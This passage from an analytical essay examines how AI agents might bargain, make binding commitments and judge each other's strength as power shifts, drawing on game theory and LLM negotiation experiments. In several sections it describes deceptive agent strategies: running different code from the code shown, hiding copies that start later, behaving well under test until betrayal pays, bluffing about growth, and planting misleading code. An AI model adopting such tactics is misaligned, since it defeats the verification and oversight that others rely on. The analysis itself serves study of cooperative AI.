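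A is in the same position if it can foresee C's offer. Merging with B would raise A's reliability score from 0.30 to 0.40, but their successor would then merge with C and reduce the score to 0.20. Suppose the first merger lasts one period and the second lasts indefinitely. A would gain 0.10 once and lose 0.10 in every later period, so it refuses if it values each period more than half as much as the one before. A's refusal also hurts B, which would have gained from the merger whether or not C joined.

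A further merger can reverse A's decision. Suppose the three-way agent would then merge with D, on terms that would cut both reliability and features to 0.20. If the successor of A and B is patient and foresees this, it will turn C down and keep its 0.40. A can then safely merge with B. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues find that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives people prefer to it are themselves unstable. An agent deciding whether to merge would therefore have to predict a chain of later mergers, and a mistake about the last one could change its decision about the first.

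Foresight offers less protection when the goal can change in small steps. Gieczewski points out that Acemoglu and colleagues assume a fixed list of possible arrangements. With such a list, a patient group may stop at an arrangement that a shortsighted group would leave. In Gieczewski's model, a city can set its tax rate at any level, and people move in or out in response. Suppose a rate of 20% attracts residents whose median voter wants 18%, a rate of 18% attracts residents whose median voter wants 16%, and so on down to 10%. The first voters may not want to end up at 10%, but they can still gain from a very small cut. Gieczewski proves that patient voters make smaller changes, so the rate moves more slowly, but the city still ends up at a rate that its median voter does not want to change.

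Gieczewski's residents vote and can leave whenever they like, whereas a merged agent weighs its goals and its founders are gone. But he shows that the result also holds for organisations that control who joins, because there too, whoever changes the policy also changes who will make the next decision. Taking in an agent as powerful as C is a large step that a farsighted founder could identify and refuse. A successor that absorbs hundreds of minor agents, giving each a fraction of a percent of the weight in its goals, is more like the city setting its tax rate, and patience would slow its drift but not stop it.

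## Whether AI agents can make promises that bind their successors

A founder that fears drift can refuse to merge, but then it has to coexist with a rival that may outgrow it. Whether their compromise lasts depends on how far the rival can bind its future self. In the two-period example, A fought because B couldn't credibly promise to leave A 0.6 of the second resource. If B could make that promise, neither would have a reason to fight, and the terms would be fixed. If B can bind itself only until its next upgrade, the two have to bargain again after each upgrade. A merged agent may drift if its founders bound it to their joint goal but left it free to merge again.

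A promise between AI agents has to survive events that rarely threaten human promises. A developer can retrain an agent, which may change its goals. The developer can also run many copies of the agent, any of which might break the promise. Or the developer can replace the agent with a different model that never promised anything.

### An outside enforcer

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "commitment device" for anything that compels an agent to keep its word, either by penalizing a breach or by making one impossible. For example, B could deposit assets from outside the dispute with a third party, which would hand them to A if B broke the deal. In the two-period example, B would gain 0.4 by breaking its promise, so a deposit worth more than that would remove the incentive to do so.

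Retraining, copying or replacing B doesn't release the deposit, as long as the contract binds whoever controls B's assets. For today's agents, that is usually the company that runs them. A doesn't have to read B's code, because the third party only has to check whether A received its share.

The third party must remain stronger than B after the upgrade. Courts can hold a company to a contract, but agents too capable for humans to control would need an enforcer of their own. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, considers an arbitrator that the agents build together and give far more computing power than any of them has. Its role might be limited to judging whether each agent intends to keep its promises. If several agents of similar ability oversee its construction, none of them can easily bias it.

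Such an arbitrator would have to keep growing as the agents grew, and the resources it used would come out of what their deals save. In the first bargaining example, agreement saved 0.2, so an arbitrator that used more than this would leave the two agents worse off together than a fight. It might also need to be far more capable than the agents to predict their behaviour. People have about 86 billion neurons and still can't predict the behaviour of a worm with 302. One commenter on the survey doubts the comparison, because researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are. An AI agent, by contrast, could hand over its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

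Without an enforcer, agents may keep their word to protect their reputations. This incentive weakens when the stakes are rising. An agent can keep small promises for years and then break a decisive one, because it no longer needs its rivals' trust once it has eliminated them.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two programs could keep a deal without an enforcer if each can read the other's code. The Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, illustrates his idea. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

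Each player now submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Always defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
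| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. A player that switches to any other program makes its rival defect and gets at most 1, so neither switches. Tennenholtz called this pair a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so changing a single character, even in a harmless upgrade, ends the cooperation. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a more tolerant program called DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other.

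The reasoning resembles Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both programs find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. A proof therefore exists, and both programs find it if their search limit is high enough.

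Suppose agent A is a DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove, within a limit on proof length, that its partner B will cooperate. After B is upgraded, A keeps cooperating if it can prove that the new version cooperates too. If the new version is so complex that the proof exceeds the limit, A defects even if B would keep the deal. B could keep the code that carries out the deal small and separate, but A would still have to verify that the rest of B can't bypass it.

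The harder problem is that code binds an agent only while that code is running. In the two-period example, A gives up its chance to fight before the upgrade, and B has to keep its side of the deal afterwards. If B's developer then installs a different program, A can't rely on a proof about the old one, and B's code can't prevent the change unless B controls its own replacement.

### How well language models read strategies

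In practice, agents would probably have to judge one another's programs without formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read code by giving them 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 88% of the strategies correctly when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance. Today's models are much better at programming and would probably score higher.

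The more B could gain by cheating, the more accurately A must predict whether B will cooperate. Suppose A judges B's program correctly with probability q, and cooperates only if it expects B to cooperate. With the payoffs above, an honest program earns B 2q on average, while a program that defects earns 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q. B does better with an honest program if q is above 75%, so 88% would be enough. If B could get 11 by exploiting A instead of 3, q would have to be above about 92%. An upgrade to B may therefore require A to judge B more accurately while also making B harder to judge.

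In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each of ten rounds, an agent could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Agents told to deceive sometimes planted misleading code, but didn't score much higher than their opponents. Each program bound its author for only one round, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer promises.

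### Whether the code shown is the code running

B could show A an honest program and run another. Inspecting B's machine would show A what that machine does, but not whether B has copies elsewhere. Trusted hardware, chips that can certify which program they run, would help with the machines A knows about. The two agents could also move to a server that neither controls, but then they depend on an outside party again. Even a complete inspection could miss something B arranged beforehand, such as a hidden copy set to start months later.

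Having B's true code may not be enough if B is a large neural network, because its plans can't simply be read from its billions of weights. Another commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's survey suggests that two such agents could exchange copies, and that each could run the other's copy in invented situations where it has a chance to betray its partner. This would catch a careless cheat, but a more capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until it had a real opportunity to betray its partner.

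Programs with imperfect knowledge of each other's code can still cooperate to some extent. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a belief about their opponent's code, and found in simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas that more transparency made more cooperation possible. With no transparency, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players defect.

### Changing what the agent wants

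B could also change its own goals so that it later wants to keep the deal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that a rational agent would do this if it expected the change to serve its old goals better. In the two-period example, if B gives itself a strong enough dislike of breaking the deal, A no longer has a reason to attack, and B is better off even by its old goals.

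This normally requires that B cares how other agents will treat it and that they can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent gains nothing by changing its utility function if nobody can threaten it or see the change.

B would do even better if it could merely pretend to change its goals. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that really changes its goals but first hides a virus that will later restore the old ones. Once changed, the agent doesn't want to revert, so it spends resources searching for traps its earlier self may have left. A has to allow for such traps too. The ability to change goals also makes reputation less useful, because an agent caught cheating could rewrite itself to be honest and win back trust.

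An agent that has changed its goal will judge later offers by its new goal, as a merged agent does. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each adopt a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. If the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip under their shared goal, they accept, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up working against paperclips.

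It could have guarded against this by refusing any later change that was worse by the standard of its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser might then trust it less, because the original goal would still determine which changes it could accept.

An agent that changes its goals passes the new ones to any copies it makes afterward, and it has a reason to build them into any successor it designs. Copies saved before the change keep the old goals, and a developer can train the new goals away or install a model that never had them. A would therefore want the developer to promise that every later version will have the new goals, and someone would have to enforce that promise.

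### How the power to commit can cause a fight

Even if agents can bind themselves perfectly, they may bind themselves to demands that can't all be met. In the first bargaining example, a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Suppose each can commit to a modest or a firm demand without knowing what the other has chosen. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B is modest | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
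| A is modest | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| A is firm | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.30 |

Either agent does better by being firm if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the other will be modest. If both think so, they fight, even though each knows the other's strength exactly and neither has lied.

The agent that commits first can avoid this. If B learns that A is already committed to a firm demand, B does better to accept 0.32 than to fight for 0.30. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both throw theirs out at once.

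Kokotajlo mainly worries that the race makes agents commit before they have thought enough. Two AIs might each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different standards of fairness. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. The two AIs meet years later and go to war over the difference.

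Kokotajlo argues that agents commit early, before they are capable enough to foresee this problem, because waiting would put them at a disadvantage. People rarely make devastating threats, but AI agents might make them more often because, unlike people, they could rewrite themselves to be sure of carrying them out.

Shifting power makes an early commitment more dangerous. Suppose A binds itself to the firm demand, which leaves B 0.32, and an upgrade then raises the value to B of fighting from 0.30 to 0.40. B will no longer accept 0.32, and A can't back down.

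*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes more flexible commitments, in which agents choose programs whose demands depend on the other agent's program. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice may have written hers to demand more from anyone who reads it before committing, so Bob may prefer to commit without reading it. An agent might also avoid learning about its rival to show that early threats can't influence it.

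DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are credible and that the agents have no private information in Fearon's sense. They can still clash because they don't know which program the other will choose, and they may lose part of the resource in finding out.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's survey points out that an agent may need the other side's cooperation to prove a commitment. This makes threats less attractive, because the target can refuse to examine evidence that a threat is real, whereas it has a reason to check a promise that benefits it. Refusing offers less protection against simple threats that anyone can understand at a glance.

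### Making a failed bargain less destructive

Agents that can't agree on who gets what may still agree to limit the damage if bargaining fails. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call such an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement. It changes how the parties play so that each is certain to do at least as well as it otherwise would have. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, which summarises a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, gives the example of two nations, Aliceland and Bobbesia, dividing territory worth 100. If their demands clash, they fight a war that leaves each at −50, which is worse than peacefully getting nothing.

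Each nation writes a program with two parts. The first bargains exactly as the nation would have bargained anyway. The second lists outcomes that the nation would accept instead of war. The lists matter only if the demands clash, in which case the programs choose an outcome that is on both lists, such as leaving the territory empty, which gives each nation 0.

Neither nation loses by adding this fallback, provided that the other doesn't bargain harder in response. But they can't count on anything better than 0, because each may leave more equal outcomes off its list in the hope that the other's list includes an outcome that favours it.

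DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents can guarantee themselves this minimum if they can verify each other's programs, know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, and commit independently. The proof also assumes that neither agent expects the other to punish it for adding a fallback, and that they have a rule for choosing among the outcomes on both lists. Under that rule, adding outcomes that are better for everyone must never leave anyone worse off.

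The guarantee helps a party only when conflict would be worse for it than complete surrender. In the first bargaining example, both agents prefer a fight to getting nothing. The guaranteed minimum is 0 for each, so the guarantee wouldn't save any of the 0.2 they waste by fighting.

When war is more destructive, a fallback can still help after power shifts, but it doesn't preserve the old terms. Suppose Bobbesia grows until a war would be worth 20 to it and still −50 to Aliceland. The fallback could give Bobbesia 20 and Aliceland 0. Aliceland avoids the damage but gets none of the territory, even if the two had agreed to split it equally. If an upgrade lets Bobbesia discard its program, Aliceland also loses this protection.

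### Contracts between language models

Wyse and colleagues had language models negotiate contracts in CT-Bench, a board game with 80 boards. On 20 boards each player can reach the goal alone, on 20 both need help, and on 40 only one needs help. Players score 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip they have left. Six models took part, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Without a contract, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced those promises. On average, they failed to pay 32% of the time, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model. The researchers then let players negotiate three kinds of enforced contract before the game. Two covered payment for particular squares, one written as code and the other in ordinary language. The third transferred points at the end. A player that couldn't make a payment required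 by the code contract scored zero.

| Contract | Both players reach the goal, all boards | Both beat what they could get alone, boards where one needs help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% |
| Squares, as code | 79% | 6% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 62% | 10% |

Code contracts helped more players finish, but contracts of every kind rarely benefited both sides when one side could manage alone. An agent that gains power ends up in that position, so the result is discouraging for deals meant to outlast a shift in power.

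The need for trust seems to explain part of the failure. In a version where players swapped chips on the spot, without any contract, both did better than they could have alone on 20% of the unequal boards.

Contracts in ordinary language did worst when both players needed help. Both players reached the goal on 46% of those boards, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a contract written as code. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the code contracts, but the models treated them as sufficient and turned down further trades that they needed.

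CT-Bench doesn't change either player's abilities after they sign a contract. Its closest equivalent to a power shift occurs on boards where one player controls the last squares before the goal. Once that player has secured its own route, it no longer needs its partner and can refuse to hand over what it owes. It did so 30% of the time without a contract and 21% of the time with a points contract, which could reward it if its partner finished. But both players could see from the start who would control those squares, and a program enforced the points contract to the end.

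### Agents that learn to commit

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained simpler agents from scratch in what they call Markov Commitment Games. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the game makes them do what they proposed. Otherwise each acts as it likes.

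In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. When they failed to reach a joint commitment, they defected, as did agents trained without the option to commit. They learned to reject plans in which they would cooperate while their partner defected. In a game about contributing to a common fund, groups of two, three, five and ten agents agreed on joint plans more than 99% of the time. The training method for this game penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting independently.

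In another game, which is closer to the problem of promises over time, an agent that gives way loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither gives way, both get 0. No deal for a single round helps both, but if they take turns giving way, each gains 1 every two rounds. The agents learned to take turns when Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once. The agent that gives way first can rely on the other to give way next because the game enforces the whole plan.

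The payoffs never change, so neither agent becomes stronger between its partner's sacrifice and its own. The agents also never have to build or check the commitment device. The results therefore show that agents can learn to use a reliable device, but not that they could make one that survives an upgrade.

### An upgrade between signing and paying

In a more decisive experiment, two agents would sign a deal, researchers would upgrade one more than the other, and either agent could then break the deal. The experiment could use the two-period game. In the first period, B gives A most of the resource and promises it a share of the resource in the second. The researchers then replace B with a more capable model, or give it more computing time, so that B becomes more likely to win a fight. The new B decides whether to hand over the promised share, ask for new terms or fight. A can also attack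 before the upgrade.

The experiment would need to separate the effect of greater strength from that of a new identity. In one group, B would become stronger but remain the same model. In a second, a different model of equal strength would take over B's role. In a third, both agents would improve equally. The researchers could repeat each version with an enforced deposit, with programs that the agents can read, with B trained to value keeping the deal, and with none of these. Some pairs would know about the upgrade when they signed and others wouldn't.

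If A often attacks when it knows B is about to be upgraded, but stops when a deposit backs B's promise, the commitment problem is probably the cause. If the upgraded B usually asks for better terms and A accepts them, renegotiation is the better description. If B keeps paying once it is strong enough to refuse, the researchers could retrain it on unrelated tasks, or give its role to another model, and see whether the payments continue.

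## Whether AI agents can know one another's present and future strength

In most of the examples so far, A and B know exactly how likely each is to win a fight, now and later. Real agents would have to estimate these chances, and each would know things about itself that the other doesn't. Even agents that can make binding promises might then fail to agree because of this private information, which is Fearon's other main explanation for war.

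### Bluffing about present strength

The first bargaining example can be changed so that only B knows how strong it is. A and B still divide a resource worth 1, and each still loses 0.1 by fighting. A makes a single demand, and B accepts it or fights. If B is strong, A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and B will accept any share of at least 0.3. If B is weak, A would win with probability 0.8, and B will accept any share of at least 0.1.

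If A demands 0.7, B accepts whether it is strong or weak. If A demands 0.9, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Let w be the probability that B is weak. The larger demand is then worth

0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 0.4w

to A, which is more than 0.7 if w is above one half. So if A thinks B is probably weak, it demands 0.9, and the two fight if B turns out to be strong.

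A strong B would like to warn A, but a weak B would give the same warning, because it gets 0.3 instead of 0.1 if A believes the warning. A therefore ignores the warning, even when it is true.

B may also know better than A how much B minds fighting. Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that selecting agents for how well they do relative to their opponents could make them spiteful. A spiteful agent counts some of its rival's losses as gains, so it loses less by fighting. If A doesn't know that B is spiteful, A may demand more than B will give up.

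### How language models bargain when one has a secret

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports an experiment on private information. A buyer and a seller negotiated how much the buyer would order and what it would pay. The buyer knew how strong demand for the product was, while the seller knew only how likely each level of demand was. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations, and the paper compares the results with what fully rational players would do.

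The models reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations, and their deals captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for rational players. Under the game's assumption that each round of waiting makes a deal less valuable, the delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gain, depending on how patient the players were.

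The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for each company's best. The best models took slightly longer to agree than the least capable ones but got more out of their deals.

The buyer's secret had little effect on how the two sides divided the gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* attributes 90% of the variation that the experiment's design caused in this split to how patient the prompts told each side to be. The buyer's secret, the models' capability and who made the first offer together account for the other 10%.

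Capability also poorly predicted which model would get better terms when models from different companies negotiated. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48%. An agent could therefore know exactly how capable its rival is and still misjudge what terms the rival will accept.

The high rate of agreement is encouraging, but the models had an easier problem than A and B would have. The seller knew the true probability of each level of demand, neither side could attack the other, and the buyer's secret didn't concern the future.

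### When A doesn't know how fast B is growing

Uncertainty about growth matters more than uncertainty about present strength when power is shifting, because A has to decide whether to fight before it sees how strong B becomes. In the two-period example, A expects 1.5 from fighting now, and B can hand over at most the whole first resource, worth 1, at the start.

Suppose that A's chance of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.7 if B is growing slowly, and to 0.3 if B is growing fast. Only B knows which, though A will also know by the later period. B sets the later terms and offers A just what it could get by fighting, which is 0.6 if B grew slowly and 0.2 if it grew fast. If r is the probability that A gives to fast growth, the most that peace can be worth to A is

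1 + 0.6(1 − r) + 0.2r = 1.6 − 0.4r.

This is less than 1.5 when r is above 0.25, so A attacks if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B is growing fast.

For example, if A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is growing quickly, peace is worth at most 1.48 to A. Fighting is worth 1.5, so A attacks. But if A's estimate is sound, there is a 70% chance that B is growing slowly and the fight is unnecessary. If A had known that B was growing slowly, B could have given it 0.9 of the first resource and 0.6 of the second. A would have had the same 1.5 as from fighting, and B would have had 0.5 instead of 0.3.

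The 25% threshold depends on who sets the terms in the later talks. If A could set them, it would get 0.8 after slow growth and 0.4 after fast growth, so it would attack only if it thought the chance of fast growth was above 75%.

B can't use a generous offer to prove that it is growing slowly. A slow-growing B would give up the whole first resource to avoid an attack, because it would still get 0.4 later, compared with 0.3 from a fight. A fast-growing B would get 0.8 later, so it has even more reason to make the same offer.

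B wants A to think that it is strong today but won't grow much stronger. A has reason to doubt both claims.

### What a copy could report

AI agents may be able to prove more about themselves than states can. A state that lets an enemy inspect its army also shows the enemy where to attack. Clifton suggests that agents could instead make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report only what the bargain requires. Agent A's copy might find a serious flaw in agent B's defences but tell A only that A has a 60% chance of winning.

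An agent can also disclose information on condition that its rival first commits to a particular agreement. In Clifton's example, one side has a secret military technology. It reveals its strength and the technology only after the other side has committed to settling the dispute by a lottery, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war, and to not using what it learns to do harm. Clifton cites a 2022 result, proved with DiGiovanni, that an efficient equilibrium always exists for agents able to disclose and commit in this way. In such an equilibrium, nothing is wasted and neither agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. If private information still leads agents to fight, the reason must be that this kind of disclosure isn't feasible.

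AI agents might not be able to learn one another's strength. Zhu and colleagues object that agents may have to reveal their source code or their strategy for making commitments, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. Clifton adds that early AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect each other or design more transparent successors. Even agents that could redesign themselves might fall behind a rival while they did so. A very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation.

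These proposals also assume that B's copy contains the information A needs. A could use the copy to find out how well B fights today, and perhaps how quickly B learns. But B's next version will depend on its developer's chips, data and research, and B may know little about them. To find out how fast B's strength will grow, A would probably have to inspect the developer too.

### How proof can cause a fight

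If agents can easily prove their strength, the strongest will do so to get better terms. Rivals will then assume that any agent that stays silent is weaker, so the strongest of the silent agents also gains by proving its strength, and so on down to the weakest. Economists call this unravelling. When agents can prove how fast they are growing, unravelling starts with the slowest-growing agent, which has the most to gain by reassuring its rivals about its future strength.

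Unravelling can start a fight that would not have happened if A had remained uncertain about B's growth. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is growing fast, which is below the 25% threshold. If B can't prove how fast it is growing, it gives A 0.98 of the first resource in either case. A expects another 0.52 later, for a total of 1.5, so it doesn't attack. A slow-growing B ends up with 0.42 and a fast-growing B with 0.82.

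If B can prove how fast it is growing, a slow-growing B does so, because it then has to give up only 0.9 of the first resource and ends up with 0.5. A fast-growing B can't prove that it is growing slowly, so A infers from the missing proof that B is growing fast, and attacks.

| A's estimate of the chance that B is growing fast | How often they fight if B can't prove its growth | How often they fight if B can |
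|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | 20% of the time |
| 50% | Always | 50% of the time |

Proof makes fights less common only if A was suspicious enough to attack without it. A fast-growing B could avoid a fight by proving its growth and binding itself to leave A 0.6 of the second resource. If B proves its growth without making that binding promise, A still faces the original commitment problem. Clifton similarly warns that small improvements in agents' ability to disclose information or make commitments could worsen conflict, even if perfect disclosure and commitment would remove these causes of it.

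### Why capability is hard to measure

For disclosure to work, agents must also be able to judge what they see. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives seven reasons to expect AI capability to be unusually hard to estimate. Some come from differences between humans and AI, because the paper is about conflict between the two. For example, biological weapons may do nothing to a computer, and AI systems may make decisions far faster than people can follow. These reasons may apply less to two AI agents, which would have more in common.

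Goldstein's other reasons also apply to two AI agents. Developers often measure capability with tests, but nobody knows how to convert a percentage of correct answers into a chance of winning a fight. The fight might be over information or control of parts of the internet, and such conflicts have little precedent. AI systems have no record of past wars for a rival to learn from. Developers don't write an AI system's strategies by hand, so even they have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. It may also behave differently in a new situation than it did in tests.

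To avoid a fight, agents need to agree about their chances of winning more than they need to be right about them. If both think A has a 60% chance when it really has 75%, they may settle on terms that are too generous to B, but they have no reason to fight. If a fight would waste 20% of the value at stake, a deal is possible as long as A's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 20 percentage points above B's estimate of A's chance.

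Goldstein accepts that humans and AI systems could agree about the odds of victory even if both found it equally hard to predict, but he doubts that they would, because they may analyse evidence in very different ways and people may be overconfident. AI agents trained on similar data with similar methods might make more of the same mistakes, which would make agreement easier. But Goldstein's point that a false claim about a rival's strength is more believable when that strength is very uncertain applies to them too.

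Growth is even harder to predict. Goldstein cites evidence that language models can suddenly gain the ability to do a task after a steady increase in training. If B might improve in this way, neither B nor its developer can tell A what the next version will be able to do. The 25% threshold still applies, because A compares the same two amounts whether or not B knows how fast it will grow. But if B doesn't know, it has no private information about its growth to disclose.

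### Growth rates that developers keep private

Developers know more than outsiders about how fast their systems are improving. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal data that included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

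Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. An agent that is gaining power would face the same difficulty, since the details that prove how fast it is improving may also help its rivals improve faster.

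METR played much the same role as the inspecting copies in Clifton's proposal, seeing the private data and publishing its main conclusions about risk without most of the details. But by those conclusions, one year could bring as much progress as anywhere from about 16 months to three years did at the earlier pace. A rival agent could hardly tell from so wide a range which side of a threshold like A's it was on.

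More access might not have settled the question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

An agent that judged Anthropic by its released models would know even less. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at those models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when one includes the unreleased models.

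Anthropic's public account was also less informative than its private one. Its public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

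The public statement matched the central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nothing here suggests that Anthropic was trying to mislead a rival, but the episode shows how a party that is gaining power can understate its growth without saying anything false.

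METR measured how fast one company was progressing, not how strong its systems were compared with anyone else's. If every developer sped up equally, relative power might not change. To judge relative power, a rival would need comparable figures for every developer.

### What agents' forecasts would settle

Researchers could test how well two agents, A and B, judge each other's strength by having them compete at something with a clear winner, such as attacking and defending a computer network. Each agent would first privately estimate A's chance of winning now and after B's next upgrade. The researchers would then run the contest many times with each version of B and compare the estimates with how often A won.

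The estimates of A's present chance of winning would show how often the two agents disagree by more than the share of the stakes a fight would destroy. If they rarely do, mistaken views of present strength are unlikely to prevent a deal. The forecasts for after the upgrade would show how often A expects a large loss of power that never happens, which might lead it to attack a slow-growing rival without good reason.

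Comparing B's forecasts about itself with A's forecasts about B would also help. If B's are no more accurate, B has no useful private information about its growth, and inspecting it wouldn't help A. If B's are much better, the researchers could let A inspect a copy of B and see how much the gap in accuracy shrinks. They could also ask B to tell A how strong it expects to become, and compare the answer with B's private forecast. If B understates its forecast, it is bluffing in the way the model predicts.

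## How quickly relative power shifts and whether agents can limit the shift

Rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself upset a compromise if the agents' relative power stays the same. Suppose each agent's chance of winning a fight equals its share of their combined capability. If A has 6 units of capability and B has 4, A's chance is 0.6. If both become ten times as capable, A's chance is still 0.6, and terms that suited both agents before still do. But if A becomes ten times as capable and B twenty times, A's chance falls to 0.43.

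### How far apart today's models are

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases on how long a task would take a human expert. A model with a ten-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. This rate describes the leading models as a group, so it doesn't show whether one agent is gaining on another.

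The leading developers seem to be close in capability. The best models listed for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in May 2026 scored between 155 and 159 on the research group Epoch AI's index of general capability, with overlapping margins of error. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

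How far open models lag depends on the skill and the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in hacking, which would probably matter more than most skills in a fight between AI agents. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

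Gaps between released models also change in jumps. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It fell another 29 days behind over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model replaced it.

### What a three-month lag means

Suppose A always has the horizon that B had three months earlier, and horizons double every 3.6 months. Three months is 0.83 of a doubling, so B's horizon is 2^0.83, or about 1.78, times A's. When A can do ten-hour tasks, B can do tasks of nearly 18 hours. A year later both horizons are about ten times longer and the ratio is still 1.78. Measured by this ratio, a steady lag leaves relative power unchanged, although the difference in hours keeps growing.

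| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 5.5 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.13 | 1.21 |
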